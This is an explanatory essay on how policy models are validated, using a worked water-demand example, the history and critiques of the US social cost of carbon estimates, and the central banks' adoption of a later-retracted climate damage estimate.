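# Models that shaped policy before they were validated: climate, pandemics, credit and AI risk

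## What it means to validate a model that informs policy

In government, a model is a simplified representation of part of the world, usually a set of equations in a computer program, that turns data and assumptions into estimates. Ministries, central banks and regulators use models to estimate quantities that nobody can observe when a decision is due, such as the harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide will do over the next century, the number of people an epidemic will put in hospital, or the share of borrowers who will default together in a recession. In the UK, a 2013 Treasury review of the models behind government policy encouraged departments to list those critical to their business. The Ministry of Defence (2025) still publishes such a list.

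Validation means testing whether a model's output matches the part of the world it describes, with evidence that its builders did not use. In climate economics, epidemic control and credit risk, officials have often acted on a model before anyone outside the team that built it had tested it this way. Some of those models later held up and others failed. Analysts of AI risk now face the same problem with their own models. Judging any of these cases fairly requires distinguishing between several different checks with similar names, because a model can pass most of them and still be wrong.

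### Four checks on one small model

Imagine a town whose water works can treat 12 million litres a day. The council wants to know whether that is enough for hot weather, and an analyst builds a model with a single equation:

demand = 4 + 0.2 × T

T is the day's highest temperature in degrees Celsius, and demand is in millions of litres a day. Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. The analyst calibrated this model by choosing the parameters 4 and 0.2, which bring the line closest to the metered use of three mild summers.

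| Day's high (°C) | Model output | Metered use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 28 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 35 (a later heatwave) | 11.0 | 13.0 |

Verification comes next, to check that the program does what its author says it does. A colleague enters 25 degrees, works out by hand that the answer should be 9.0, and sees 9.0 on the screen. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) distinguishes verification, which determines how well the computer model solves its own equations, from validation, which determines how well it represents the real system. A second team then reproduces the work by downloading the code and data, rerunning everything and getting the published figures to the last decimal. Reproduction can expose a mistyped number or a missing file, and it makes the work open to inspection, but the National Research Council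 adds that a model is only as good as its validated relationship to the real world.

The heatwave is the validation test, and the model fails it. The council expected a surplus of a million litres a day at 35 degrees but has a shortfall of a million, because in real heat people fill paddling pools and water their lawns all evening, which they had no reason to do in three mild summers. The earlier checks could not have caught this because they covered only the model and the data that went into it. DESNZ, the UK's energy department, makes the same distinction when it tells analysts in its guidance that a toolkit's output will be fit for purpose if its inputs and formulae are correct, but that a model's output may still not be.

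A holdout test would not have revealed the fault in the town's model. In this kind of test, which the National Research Council recommends, the analyst sets some data aside, builds the model without them and then tries to predict them. If the town's analyst had fitted the equation to two summers and predicted the third, the model would have passed, because all three summers were mild. A backtest, which compares past predictions with what happened, has the same weakness. It has another if the analyst reruns today's model on old data instead of using the predictions as first issued, because whoever built today's model already knew how things turned out. New evidence helps only if it covers the conditions in which people will use the model.

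The National Research Council illustrates this with falling balls. A model that includes gravity but not air resistance, fitted to drops of a bowling ball, predicts bowling balls well but basketballs and baseballs poorly. Adding air resistance and measurements from all three balls improves the model. But the goal is to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, when the tower is only 60 metres high and nobody has dropped a softball from it. The Council says that how much extra uncertainty to attach to that prediction is an open research question. It calls the conditions in which a prediction deserves trust the domain of applicability, and concedes that no mathematical theory yet determines the boundaries of this domain.

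### Why no test proves a model true

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), published in *Science*, makes the best-known argument against claiming too much for a model. It argues that models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those American agencies were using to assess a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, cannot be verified or validated. The paper uses "verify" to mean prove true, which is much stronger than checking code, and objects to "validate" wherever the word implies that a model represents reality accurately.

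They start from the difference between closed and open systems. Proof is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic because everything relevant is inside it. Natural systems are open. A model of water moving through rock, for example, relies on measurements taken in a few places, which themselves rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry, and it averages over blocks that may be metres or kilometres wide. If the model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, though the modeller may not be able to tell which assumption is at fault. They thought agreement was even less informative, because more than one model can produce the same output.

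The town's equation shows how easily that happens. A rival equation could be identical up to 28 degrees and then climb by 0.5 instead of 0.2 for each further degree. The two would give the same results for the mild summers, but at 35 degrees the town's equation gives 11.0 and the rival gives 13.1. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the analyst counted the constant 4 as household use, but 2 of it is really water leaking from cracked mains. The total would still match the meter at the works, but the model would wrongly estimate that mending the mains saves no water.

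Inferring that a model is true because it fits the data well is a logical fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues argue that a good fit can still confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the agreeing observations, the more probable it is that the model's basic conception is sound. They are more critical of hydrologists' habit of calibrating a model on half the data and "verifying" it on the other half. The model seldom fits the second half, so the modeller adjusts the parameters again, which is further calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of supposedly validated groundwater models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed. Five cases from one field are weak evidence about models in general, though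 Oreskes and colleagues suspect that the logical point also holds for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

### Fitness for a stated use

Oreskes and colleagues saw models mainly as guides to further study, and put the burden on modellers to show how far a model corresponds to the world. An official who has to set a limit or size a reservoir needs a more definite standard. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker proposed testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. She shared the worry about overconfidence, and thought that talk of "confirming the model" also encouraged it. Most models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true.

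On this view the town's equation is adequate for planning the next day's pumping in an ordinary summer, when its errors are 0.2 million litres or less, but not for deciding whether the works are big enough. The National Research Council considers it almost always empty to say only that a model "is valid". A useful statement specifies the quantity, the accuracy needed and the use. British practice follows the same principle. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the guidance for all analysis in UK government, defines validation by the needs of the intended users and requires someone other than the analyst to carry out the formal checks.

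One objection is that no one can meet this standard. Parker discusses Joel Katzav, who doubts that evaluators can settle whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins, and who would have them ask only whether the results are real possibilities. She replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. Her reply seems right, but it limits how policymakers can use the models. A model that is adequate only for showing what could happen may justify a precaution, but it cannot justify a figure quoted to the nearest dollar.

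### What can be tested, and how soon

Some model outputs can be checked the next day. The National Research Council reports that in Norman, Oklahoma, 90 per cent of daily high temperatures fell within 6 degrees Fahrenheit of the National Weather Service's forecast. For the crude rule that tomorrow will be like today, the equivalent margin was 14 degrees. Each day adds another comparison. *Escape from model land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls such tasks "weather-like". In "climate-like" tasks no such comparison is available, so confidence has to rest on judgement about the quality of the model.

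The most obvious reason a model can't be tested directly before it is used is that the outcome it predicts may be decades away. A projection of the town's water demand in 2060 can't be compared with actual demand until 2060, long after the council has laid the pipes. Until then, evaluators can only test the model indirectly. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a breached reactor. Nobody wants to test it directly, but scientists can check it against releases of other substances elsewhere. Accurate predictions over flat ground are then rather weak evidence that the model would work for a reactor among hills.

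Years of observation can provide hardly any evidence about the probability of a rare event. Suppose one model estimates the chance of a drought that empties a reservoir at 0.5 per cent a year, and another estimates it at 2 per cent. The chance of seeing no such drought in twenty years is 90 per cent on the first model (0.995 to the twentieth power) and 67 per cent on the second. Twenty years without such a drought therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.4 to 1, even though the two estimates differ fourfold.

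Many policy models produce conditional projections rather than forecasts. They estimate what would happen if certain assumptions held, as in the temperatures that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes for different paths of emissions. At most one path will come about, so most of the projections can never be checked against what happened. If the projection for that path is wrong, a critic still has to work out whether it missed because its assumptions did not hold or missed even though they did.

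Finally, a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In the hot-week example, the town will use 13 million litres a day without restrictions and 11 million with a ban on garden hoses. The council imposes the ban whenever the published forecast exceeds 12 million. No published forecast can come true, because any figure above 12 million reduces use to 11 million, and any other figure leaves it at 13 million. A forecast that causes its own failure in this way is self-defeating. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe the same problem with COVID-19 cases and social distancing in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

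But Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. If households cut back more as the forecast rises, so that use equals 18 minus half the forecast, a published forecast of 12 produces use of exactly 12. In the council's case, the jump in use at the ban rules out a correct public forecast.

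Self-fulfilling forecasts create the opposite hazard. When a website predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor clicks. The resulting data agree with the model even if little insight went into it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to echo chambers. Such a model can easily pass a backtest. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that shape events and still stay calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but it warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

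Boeken and colleagues recommend publishing a forecast for each possible decision, in this case 13 without the ban and 11 with it. Both forecasts can be right whatever the council decides, provided that publishing them affects water use only through the ban. That condition fails if, for example, residents read the forecasts and fill their bathtubs. Even when it holds, the council observes only the outcome of the decision it makes. Estimating what would have happened under the other decision, the counterfactual, requires another model.

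### Three routes from model to decision

In a crisis, modellers advise ministers directly and within days, as with the Imperial College epidemic simulation of March 2020, and may have no time to validate their models. The AQuA Book tells analysts in that position to deal with the greatest risks first and to state the limitations in writing. The National Research Council describes two extreme attitudes to such a model: treating the best one available as a stand-in for reality, or refusing to use any until somebody has proved it accurate. It finds the first scientifically weak, though tempting when officials must decide whether to evacuate a coast before a possible tsunami. The second sounds rigorous but can prevent necessary action.

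Officials can also write a number from a model into routine appraisal, as they have done with the social cost of carbon. The town might adopt a standard figure for water use per resident and apply it to every housing application. There is plenty of time to test the model, but planners who have never seen the equation go on using its result for years, and none of them has the job of checking it.

Regulators sometimes write a formula, or its result, into binding rules, as they have with bank capital requirements. An American court once had to decide how much testing such a model needs. The Environmental Protection Agency had relaxed the sulphur dioxide limits of two power plants near Cleveland, using a model called CRSTER in place of one that overstated the plants' effect on the air. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), a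 federal appeals court held the decision arbitrary and capricious in February 1986 because nobody had validated CRSTER at the plants' locations. In a second opinion that year, Judge Merritt recalled that the court had then ordered the parties to propose a programme for validating it there. In effect, the judges asked for evidence that the model was fit for its stated use in the place where it would be used. Writing a formula into law also gives the people it binds a reason to change their behaviour in response, and the formula can lose its original accuracy as a result.

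### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare a carbon price with an epidemic simulation or a capital rule:

1. What decision did the authorities take, and how much did it depend on the model?
2. What testing existed at that date?
3. Who tested the model later, and how independent were they of its authors?
4. What did they find?

The second question guards against hindsight, because a decision can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time even if the model later turns out to be wrong. The fourth must be answered for the way the authorities used the model, regardless of how it performed elsewhere. In the invented town, the council kept its works at 12 million litres a day because of the equation. By then colleagues had checked the code, fitted the equation to three mild summers and rerun it. A later test against the town's water meter readings during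 a heatwave showed that the equation's estimate was 2 million litres a day too low at 35 degrees.

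## The models behind the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated present dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American regulators need this estimate because Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. Suppose a refrigerator standard costs 500 million dollars and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions. Ignoring its other benefits, the standard is worth its cost if a tonne does 65 dollars of harm, but not if it does 5. Both estimates of harm appear in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), which gave federal agencies a common set of estimates.

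The group calculated its estimates of the social cost of carbon with three integrated assessment models, which link a model of the economy to a simplified model of the climate to compare policies. The economist William Nordhaus first presented DICE in 1990. Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European decision-makers, and Richard Tol built FUND in the early 1990s, originally to study transfers of capital between countries.

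### From a tonne of gas to a dollar figure

The three models follow the same steps, starting with projections of population, economic output and emissions. Equations for the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, oceans and land, convert the emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Other equations convert that concentration into warming. Their key parameter is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The damage function then converts warming into lost economic output, and discounting converts future losses into a present value.

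To price a single tonne, the analyst runs the chain twice:

1. Run the model on baseline emissions and record the damage in every year.
2. Add a small pulse of extra emissions in one year, say 2010, and run it again.
3. Subtract the first series of damages from the second, year by year.
4. Discount each year's difference back to 2010 and add up the results.
5. Divide the total by the size of the pulse.

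DICE and FUND count tonnes of carbon, so a final multiplication by 12/44 gives the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

The models differ most in their damage functions. DICE uses one equation for the whole world, in which losses grow with the square of the warming. These losses include an allowance for catastrophe, which Nordhaus estimated from a survey of experts. In DICE, lost output also reduces investment, so harm in one year leaves the economy smaller in the next. This effect alone raises the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent.

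In PAGE, Hope divided the world into eight regions and treated the exponent as uncertain, ranging from 1 to 3. The chance of a catastrophe starts to rise once warming passes a threshold, which is also uncertain. Hope also assumed a lot of adaptation, with rich countries eventually able to avoid up to 90 per cent of the economic harm from warming beyond 2 degrees, and developing countries half of theirs.

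Tol's FUND has sixteen regions and eight sectors, including farming, energy, health and sea level rise, each with its own equation. Damage depends on both the speed and the size of the temperature rise, and people become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Because crops benefit from extra carbon dioxide and cold regions benefit from warmth, slow and moderate warming can bring a net gain. FUND has no separate allowance for catastrophe.

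### Damage at 2 degrees and at 6

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, gives the general form of the DICE damage function, with two parameters for the modeller to choose. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who worried about extreme warming, proposed adding a further term to one version of it. The two equations below give the share of output that remains after warming of T degrees Celsius:

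DICE: 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)^2)

Weitzman: 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)^2 + (T/6.081)^6.754)

At 2 degrees of warming, the squared term is 0.0096 and Weitzman's extra term is only 0.0005, so including the extra term barely changes the result. At 6 degrees, the squared term is 0.086 and the extra term is 0.913. The denominator of Weitzman's fraction is then almost exactly 2, so the estimated loss is about half of the world's output.

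| Warming (°C) | Output lost, DICE (%) | Output lost, Weitzman (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 24.6 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 50.0 |

No measurement can show which column is right, because no modern economy has experienced 6 degrees of warming. Nordhaus calibrated DICE at 2.5 degrees and extrapolated the damage curve to higher temperatures. Weitzman's curve is no better supported, but it shows how widely estimates of damage at those temperatures can differ and still fit the evidence.

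How much this matters depends on the discount rate, because a high rate gives less weight to damage in the distant decades when extreme warming would occur. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon found that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, about 80 per cent of the DICE figure came from years with warming of 3 degrees or less. The share fell to 55 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent, and to 45 per cent at 2.5 per cent. If an agency chooses the lowest rate, more than half of its DICE estimate therefore comes from warming above 3 degrees, where nobody can check the damage curve.

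### Discounting a century of harm

Suppose a tonne emitted today will do 100 dollars of harm in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the present value of that harm is 100 divided by 1.03 to the hundredth power, or 5.20 dollars. At 2.5 per cent it is 8.46 dollars, and at 5 per cent it is 76 cents. The same harm counts for about eleven times as much at the lowest rate as at the highest.

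Economists often derive the rate from an equation named after Frank Ramsey:

R = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which people value the future less simply because it is later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Nordhaus chose values to match market data. He set δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and g at about 2 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 per cent. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, argued on ethical grounds that later generations should count almost equally. He set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. The 100 dollars of harm is worth 47 cents today at Nordhaus's rate and about 25 dollars at Stern's.

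The interagency group thought the lower rates hard to justify. It pointed out that, on one standard theory of saving, people who held Stern's values would save 93 per cent of their income. Its central rate of 3 per cent is close to the after-tax return on safe government bonds, and its 5 per cent rate is close to the after-tax return on shares. It added a 2.5 per cent rate because uncertainty about future interest rates favours a lower rate. If the rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, the 100 dollars is worth either 36.97 or 0.76 today, and 18.87 on average. The single rate that gives 18.87 is about 1.7 per cent, well below the midpoint of 3 per cent.

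### How the interagency group ran the models

Until 2008 an agency could leave out climate damage altogether. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did so in its 2006 fuel economy rule for light trucks, arguing that published estimates varied too widely. As Metcalf and Stock (2017) recount in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a federal appeals court found the omission arbitrary and capricious and held that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed 7 dollars a tonne, the average of a global estimate of 14 dollars and a domestic figure of zero, while other agencies chose different values.

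In 2009 the White House's economic council and budget office convened the working group to replace this patchwork. The group standardised the inputs to the three models and left their equations almost unchanged. It used five scenarios for population, output and emissions, most of which assumed no new climate policy. It chose a probability distribution for climate sensitivity with a median of 3 degrees and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5. It ran every combination of model and scenario 10,000 times, which produced 150,000 results at each discount rate, and gave each model and scenario equal weight. The runs went to the year 2300, so the group had to extend the scenarios, which stopped at 2100.

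The table shows the results for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. Each single-model row is an average over the five scenarios, calculated from the group's detailed results.

| | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9.0 | 28.3 | 42.2 |
| PAGE | 6.5 | 29.9 | 49.4 |
| FUND | −1.4 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| Published average | 4.7 | 21.4 | 35.1 |

A fourth published value, 64.9 dollars, is the 95th percentile of all the results at a 3 per cent discount rate and represents worse-than-expected outcomes. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, 2011) describes 21 dollars as the central value, with 5, 35 and 65 dollars for sensitivity analysis.

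The average hides a sharp disagreement between the models. At a 3 per cent discount rate, an extra tonne does nearly 30 dollars of harm in DICE and PAGE but 6 in FUND, so none of the estimates is close to the average of 21. At 5 per cent, an extra tonne is slightly beneficial in FUND. Even for small temperature rises, where the models should agree most closely, damage in FUND was below the 5th percentile of PAGE's range and damage in DICE was near the 95th. Metcalf and Stock observe that by weighting the models equally, the group took no position on which was best.

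The group called its values provisional and asked for a thorough review of the damage functions. It said that so little data linked warming to economic loss that it could find no better way to convert one into the other without starting its own research programme. It intended the figure only for rules with a small effect on global emissions, and left open whether it was suitable for anything larger.

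### The rules that used the result

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, searched the government's official journal up to March 2017 and listed 160 regulatory actions that cited a social cost of carbon or of another greenhouse gas. The list counts proposals and final rules separately, so there are fewer than 160 distinct rules. Most came from the Department of Energy and covered appliances and equipment such as water heaters, clothes dryers, vending machines and commercial ice makers. The larger entries include the 2010 fuel economy and emission standards for cars, the 2012 limits on mercury from coal-fired power stations, and the 2015 Clean Power Plan, which regulated carbon dioxide from existing power stations.

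In 2013 and 2016 the group reran its method with newer versions of the models. The central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from 26 dollars in the 2010 report to 42 dollars in the 2016 report, partly because Nordhaus and Hope had revised their damage functions and added sea level rise. This raised the estimated benefits of a rule that cut 2020 emissions by a million tonnes by about 16 million dollars.

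Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation in which the social cost of carbon had been the deciding factor. It had more influence in court. In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado rescinded a coal lease in the Gunnison National Forest because the Bureau of Land Management had counted the economic benefits of more mining but none of the climate costs. The bureau had argued that no standard method existed for measuring those costs, but the judge said the interagency group had produced one.

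### Pindyck's critique

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that the models are close to useless for policy and that using them "suggests a level of knowledge and precision that is simply illusory". He thought Nordhaus's early model had been a real help in understanding how emissions, warming and the economy interact, but he objected to using later models derived from it to measure the social cost of carbon.

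Pindyck first argued that modellers can choose their inputs freely. Nordhaus's assumptions implied a cost of about 20 dollars a tonne or less, and Stern's implied more than 200. Pindyck argued that each man would have reached the other's conclusions if he had used the other's assumptions. He quoted a colleague who boasted that he could "make a model tie my shoe laces".

The climate sensitivity also troubled him, although it at least has science behind it. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as changes in water vapour and cloud, that cause more warming. The interagency group adopted a simple model by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, in which the sensitivity equals the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2 degrees, divided by 1 − f, where f is the total strength of the feedbacks. The sensitivity is 3 degrees if f is 0.6, 4 degrees if f is 0.7 and 6 degrees if f is 0.8. A small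 error in f therefore produces a large error in the estimated warming, and Roe and Baker simply assumed that the uncertainty in f follows a bell curve.

Pindyck was harshest about the damage functions, which he called "completely made up". No economic theory determines their shape, and Tol introduced equations in FUND with the words "the assumed model is". Modellers typically choose parameters so that a few degrees of warming would reduce output by a few per cent, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the UN climate panel's estimate of a loss of 1 to 5 per cent for 4 degrees of warming, but the panel had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models, so the support was circular.

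Pindyck also thought that warming was more likely to slow the growth of output than to lower its level. Slower growth compounds, so an economy that grows at 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2 is about 9 per cent smaller after a century, and the gap keeps widening. The damage functions are also calibrated to mild warming, so they contain no information about a catastrophe. Pindyck considered the risk of one the main reason to pay for cutting emissions.

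He suggested an alternative closer to how analysts approached nuclear war during the Cold War. They had no data on how likely an exchange was, so they reasoned from plausible scenarios. Economists and climate scientists could agree on a range of catastrophic losses, attach rough probabilities and work out what it would be worth paying to avoid them. He did not think ignorance was a reason to wait, and compared cutting emissions to buying insurance. He saw a case for a carbon tax, with the interagency group's figure as a starting point.

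### The replies

John Weyant of Stanford, who directs the modelling forum that supplied the group's scenarios, replied in 2017. In Metcalf and Stock's summary, he argued that the uncertainty comes mostly from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge and much less from flaws in the models. A modeller can't write down the true damage function because nobody knows it. Weyant wanted researchers to report the range of results better and conceded that much work remained before the models could deal credibly with catastrophic risk.

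Metcalf and Stock, who had both served in the Obama administration, considered the problem from the position of an agency writing a rule. The agency needs a number because without one, its cost-benefit analysis treats the harm as zero, the one value almost everyone agrees is wrong. They compared five replacements for the interagency method, including a separate figure for each agency, an average of the world's existing carbon prices, and a model built and run by the government. They judged each by whether it used the best science, whether outsiders could follow and repeat it, whether experts could review and update it, whether it guided further research, and whether it would withstand political and legal challenges.

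The expert panel that Pindyck favoured would not be very transparent. Its members would still have to work out how emissions lead to harm, but they would do so in their heads, where outsiders could not change one assumption and see the effect. If the panel could not use the models, it would also lose many of the people who know the subject best. Metcalf and Stock expected the appointments to bring politics into the panel, since governments usually balance such panels by viewpoint.

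Weyant's reply leaves much of Pindyck's case unanswered. Even if the uncertainty lies in the science, the damage function is still a guess, and an average quoted as 21.4 dollars still looks more precise than it is. Metcalf and Stock have the better answer, because Pindyck's alternative contains the same guesses. His panel would need a probability of catastrophe, a size for it and a discount rate. An equation at least makes such choices visible. Anyone can replace Nordhaus's curve with Weitzman's and see the loss at 6 degrees rise from 8 per cent to 50. But their objection applies mainly to a panel that is forbidden to use models and publishes only a final figure, and much less to one that uses models and publishes each member's probabilities.

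### The 2017 review and the 2023 revision

The budget office had meanwhile commissioned the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the method. Their report, *Valuing Climate Damages*, appeared in January 2017. It mainly recommended that the government stop averaging three complete models and split the calculation into four modules, for population and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists could then build and test each module against research in their own field. The report also called for a simple climate model that passed defined diagnostic tests, discount rates tied to economic growth, and an update about every five years.

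Two months later President Trump disbanded the interagency group, and agencies began to count only harm inside the United States, which brought the figure below 10 dollars. President Biden re-established the group in 2021. It returned to the 2016 estimates, and adjusting for inflation raised the figure from 42 dollars to 51.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out the overhaul that the Academies had recommended and published it in December 2023 with a rule on methane from oil and gas production. The agency replaced the three old models with separate modules. For damages, it used three sources side by side: two sets of estimates based on studies of particular harms, such as heat deaths and crop losses, and one statistical summary of earlier published estimates. It put the social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at 120, 190 and 340 dollars, using discount rates that start near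 2.5, 2 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

The rise in the social cost of carbon from 51 to 190 dollars a ton partly reflects newer evidence about damage and partly reflects a lower discount rate. For 100 dollars of damage a century away, lowering a constant discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent raises the present value from 5.20 to 13.80 dollars, even without new evidence about the climate.

### Which links have been tested

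Nobody can check the social cost of carbon as a whole against observations, because that would require comparing two versions of the next three centuries that differ only by one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. Evaluators have to test each step of the calculation separately, and some steps are much easier to test than others.

Emissions projections can be tested as the years pass. The group's five scenarios projected fossil and industrial emissions of between 33.2 and 38.0 billion tonnes for 2020. Actual emissions were about 37 billion tonnes in 2019 and about 35 billion in 2020, during the pandemic, so the first decade ended within the projected range. This is a weak test of the later projections, which range from 12.8 to 117.9 billion tonnes by 2100.

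The physics of warming is the best-tested part of these models. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 temperature projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between projected and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. Scientists have also checked the climate sensitivity against measured warming and the climates of the distant past. In 2021 the UN panel put its likely range at 2.5 to 4 degrees, narrower than the 2 to 4.5 degrees in its 2007 report. Pindyck's suggestion that the strength of the feedbacks might be unknowable for the foreseeable future now looks too pessimistic.

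These successes are in climate science, however, and the economists' models contain only simplified versions of it. Simon Dietz and colleagues compared the two in 2021 and found that warming followed emissions far too slowly in most of the economic models.

The evidence on damages is patchy. Economists have measured how hot years affect harvests, deaths, work and economic growth, and the *American Climate Prospectus* of 2014 combined property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate future losses on the US East Coast. Metcalf and Stock were optimistic that such work would improve the damage functions. But the effects of a hot year differ from those of a hot century, in which people would have time to adapt and damage would have time to accumulate. Pindyck pointed out that the data do not show what happens in the decades after a rise of 5 degrees. The estimates can be fragile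 even within the range of the data, and one that central banks adopted in 2024 has since been retracted. No one has ever tested the catastrophe terms in DICE and PAGE.

The choice of discount rate depends only partly on evidence. Analysts can observe what savers earn on bonds and shares over a few decades, but they can't establish by observation how much people alive today owe to people in 2200. That judgment changes the estimated social cost of carbon as much as any other part of the calculation.

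### Withdrawal of the estimates

On 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates in the order *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), citing "a poor basis in empirical science" among other faults. The Department of Transportation stopped using the estimates nine days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members of Congress thought the method broke federal guidance, while others thought the values were out of date and too low.

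In May 2025, the White House's acting regulatory chief, Clark (2025), told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on emissions in few cases, if any. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure. If an appeals court requires such a calculation, agencies are to ask the Department of Justice whether they can decline to apply the ruling more widely.

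Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great. Two of those he listed, the step from climate to economic harm and the discount rate, had also troubled Pindyck, but Pindyck drew the opposite conclusion and regarded deep uncertainty as a reason to buy insurance. Clark's list opens with doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, although that is the best-tested link between emissions and economic harm. Michael Greenstone, one of the economists who had described the 2010 process, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

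In February 2026 the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and counted no climate costs. According to *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, 2026), the agency argued that the repeal would change the temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The same could be said of almost any single rule, and Resources for the Future objects that small changes add up across many policies. The EPA estimated a gain of up to $1 trillion by mid-century, while Resources for the Future calculated a loss of at least $700 billion for cars and light trucks alone. Part of the gap comes from a separate dispute over how much drivers save on fuel.

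Other repeals have followed. *Environmental Protection Agency*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes the repeal of most carbon standards for fossil-fuel power stations, effective 16 November. Late that October, the administration announced that it would also rescind the methane rule with which the EPA had published the $190 estimate (Zycher, 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

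## A climate damage estimate adopted by central banks and then retracted

A group of central banks adopted a new estimate of climate damage, about three times as high as its old one, eleven weeks before the Trump administration withdrew the social cost of carbon. The estimate was based on *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany published in *Nature* in April 2024. They projected that by 2049 climate change would make world income 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of 38 trillion dollars a year. They retracted the paper less than twenty months after publication, after other researchers reran the analysis and found two faults.

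The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the estimate. The NGFS publishes scenarios that banks and their supervisors use to assess climate risk. The dates below come from the NGFS, PIK and Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks withdrawn research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the paper |
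| July 2024 | *Nature* corrects misprinted decimals in it |
| 5 November 2024 | The NGFS publishes its Phase V scenarios, with a damage function from the paper |
| 6 August 2025 | *Nature* publishes the first critique, and the authors post a revised analysis |
| Mid-August 2025 | *Nature* publishes the second critique |
| 22 August 2025 | The NGFS has a notice about the critiques on its website |
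| 3 December 2025 | The authors retract the paper, and the NGFS issues a statement |

### From regional weather to a global loss

Many earlier studies compared whole countries. Kotz and colleagues divided them into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations. They used five climate variables: average temperature, its variability, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. For a single variable C, the core of their equation looks like this:

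growth in year t = b0 × ΔC(t) + b1 × ΔC(t−1) + … + b10 × ΔC(t−10) + other terms

ΔC is the change in the variable from one year to the next. The coefficients b1 to b10 are the lags, which measure how a change in climate affects growth up to ten years later. The full equation also lets each effect differ between regions. From there the method runs as follows:

1. Estimate the coefficients from past growth and weather, by regression.
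2. Take projections of future temperature and rainfall for each region.
3. Apply the coefficients to the projected changes and add up the effects, year after year.
4. Average the regional losses, weighted by population.
5. Repeat the calculation on many resampled versions of the data to get a range.

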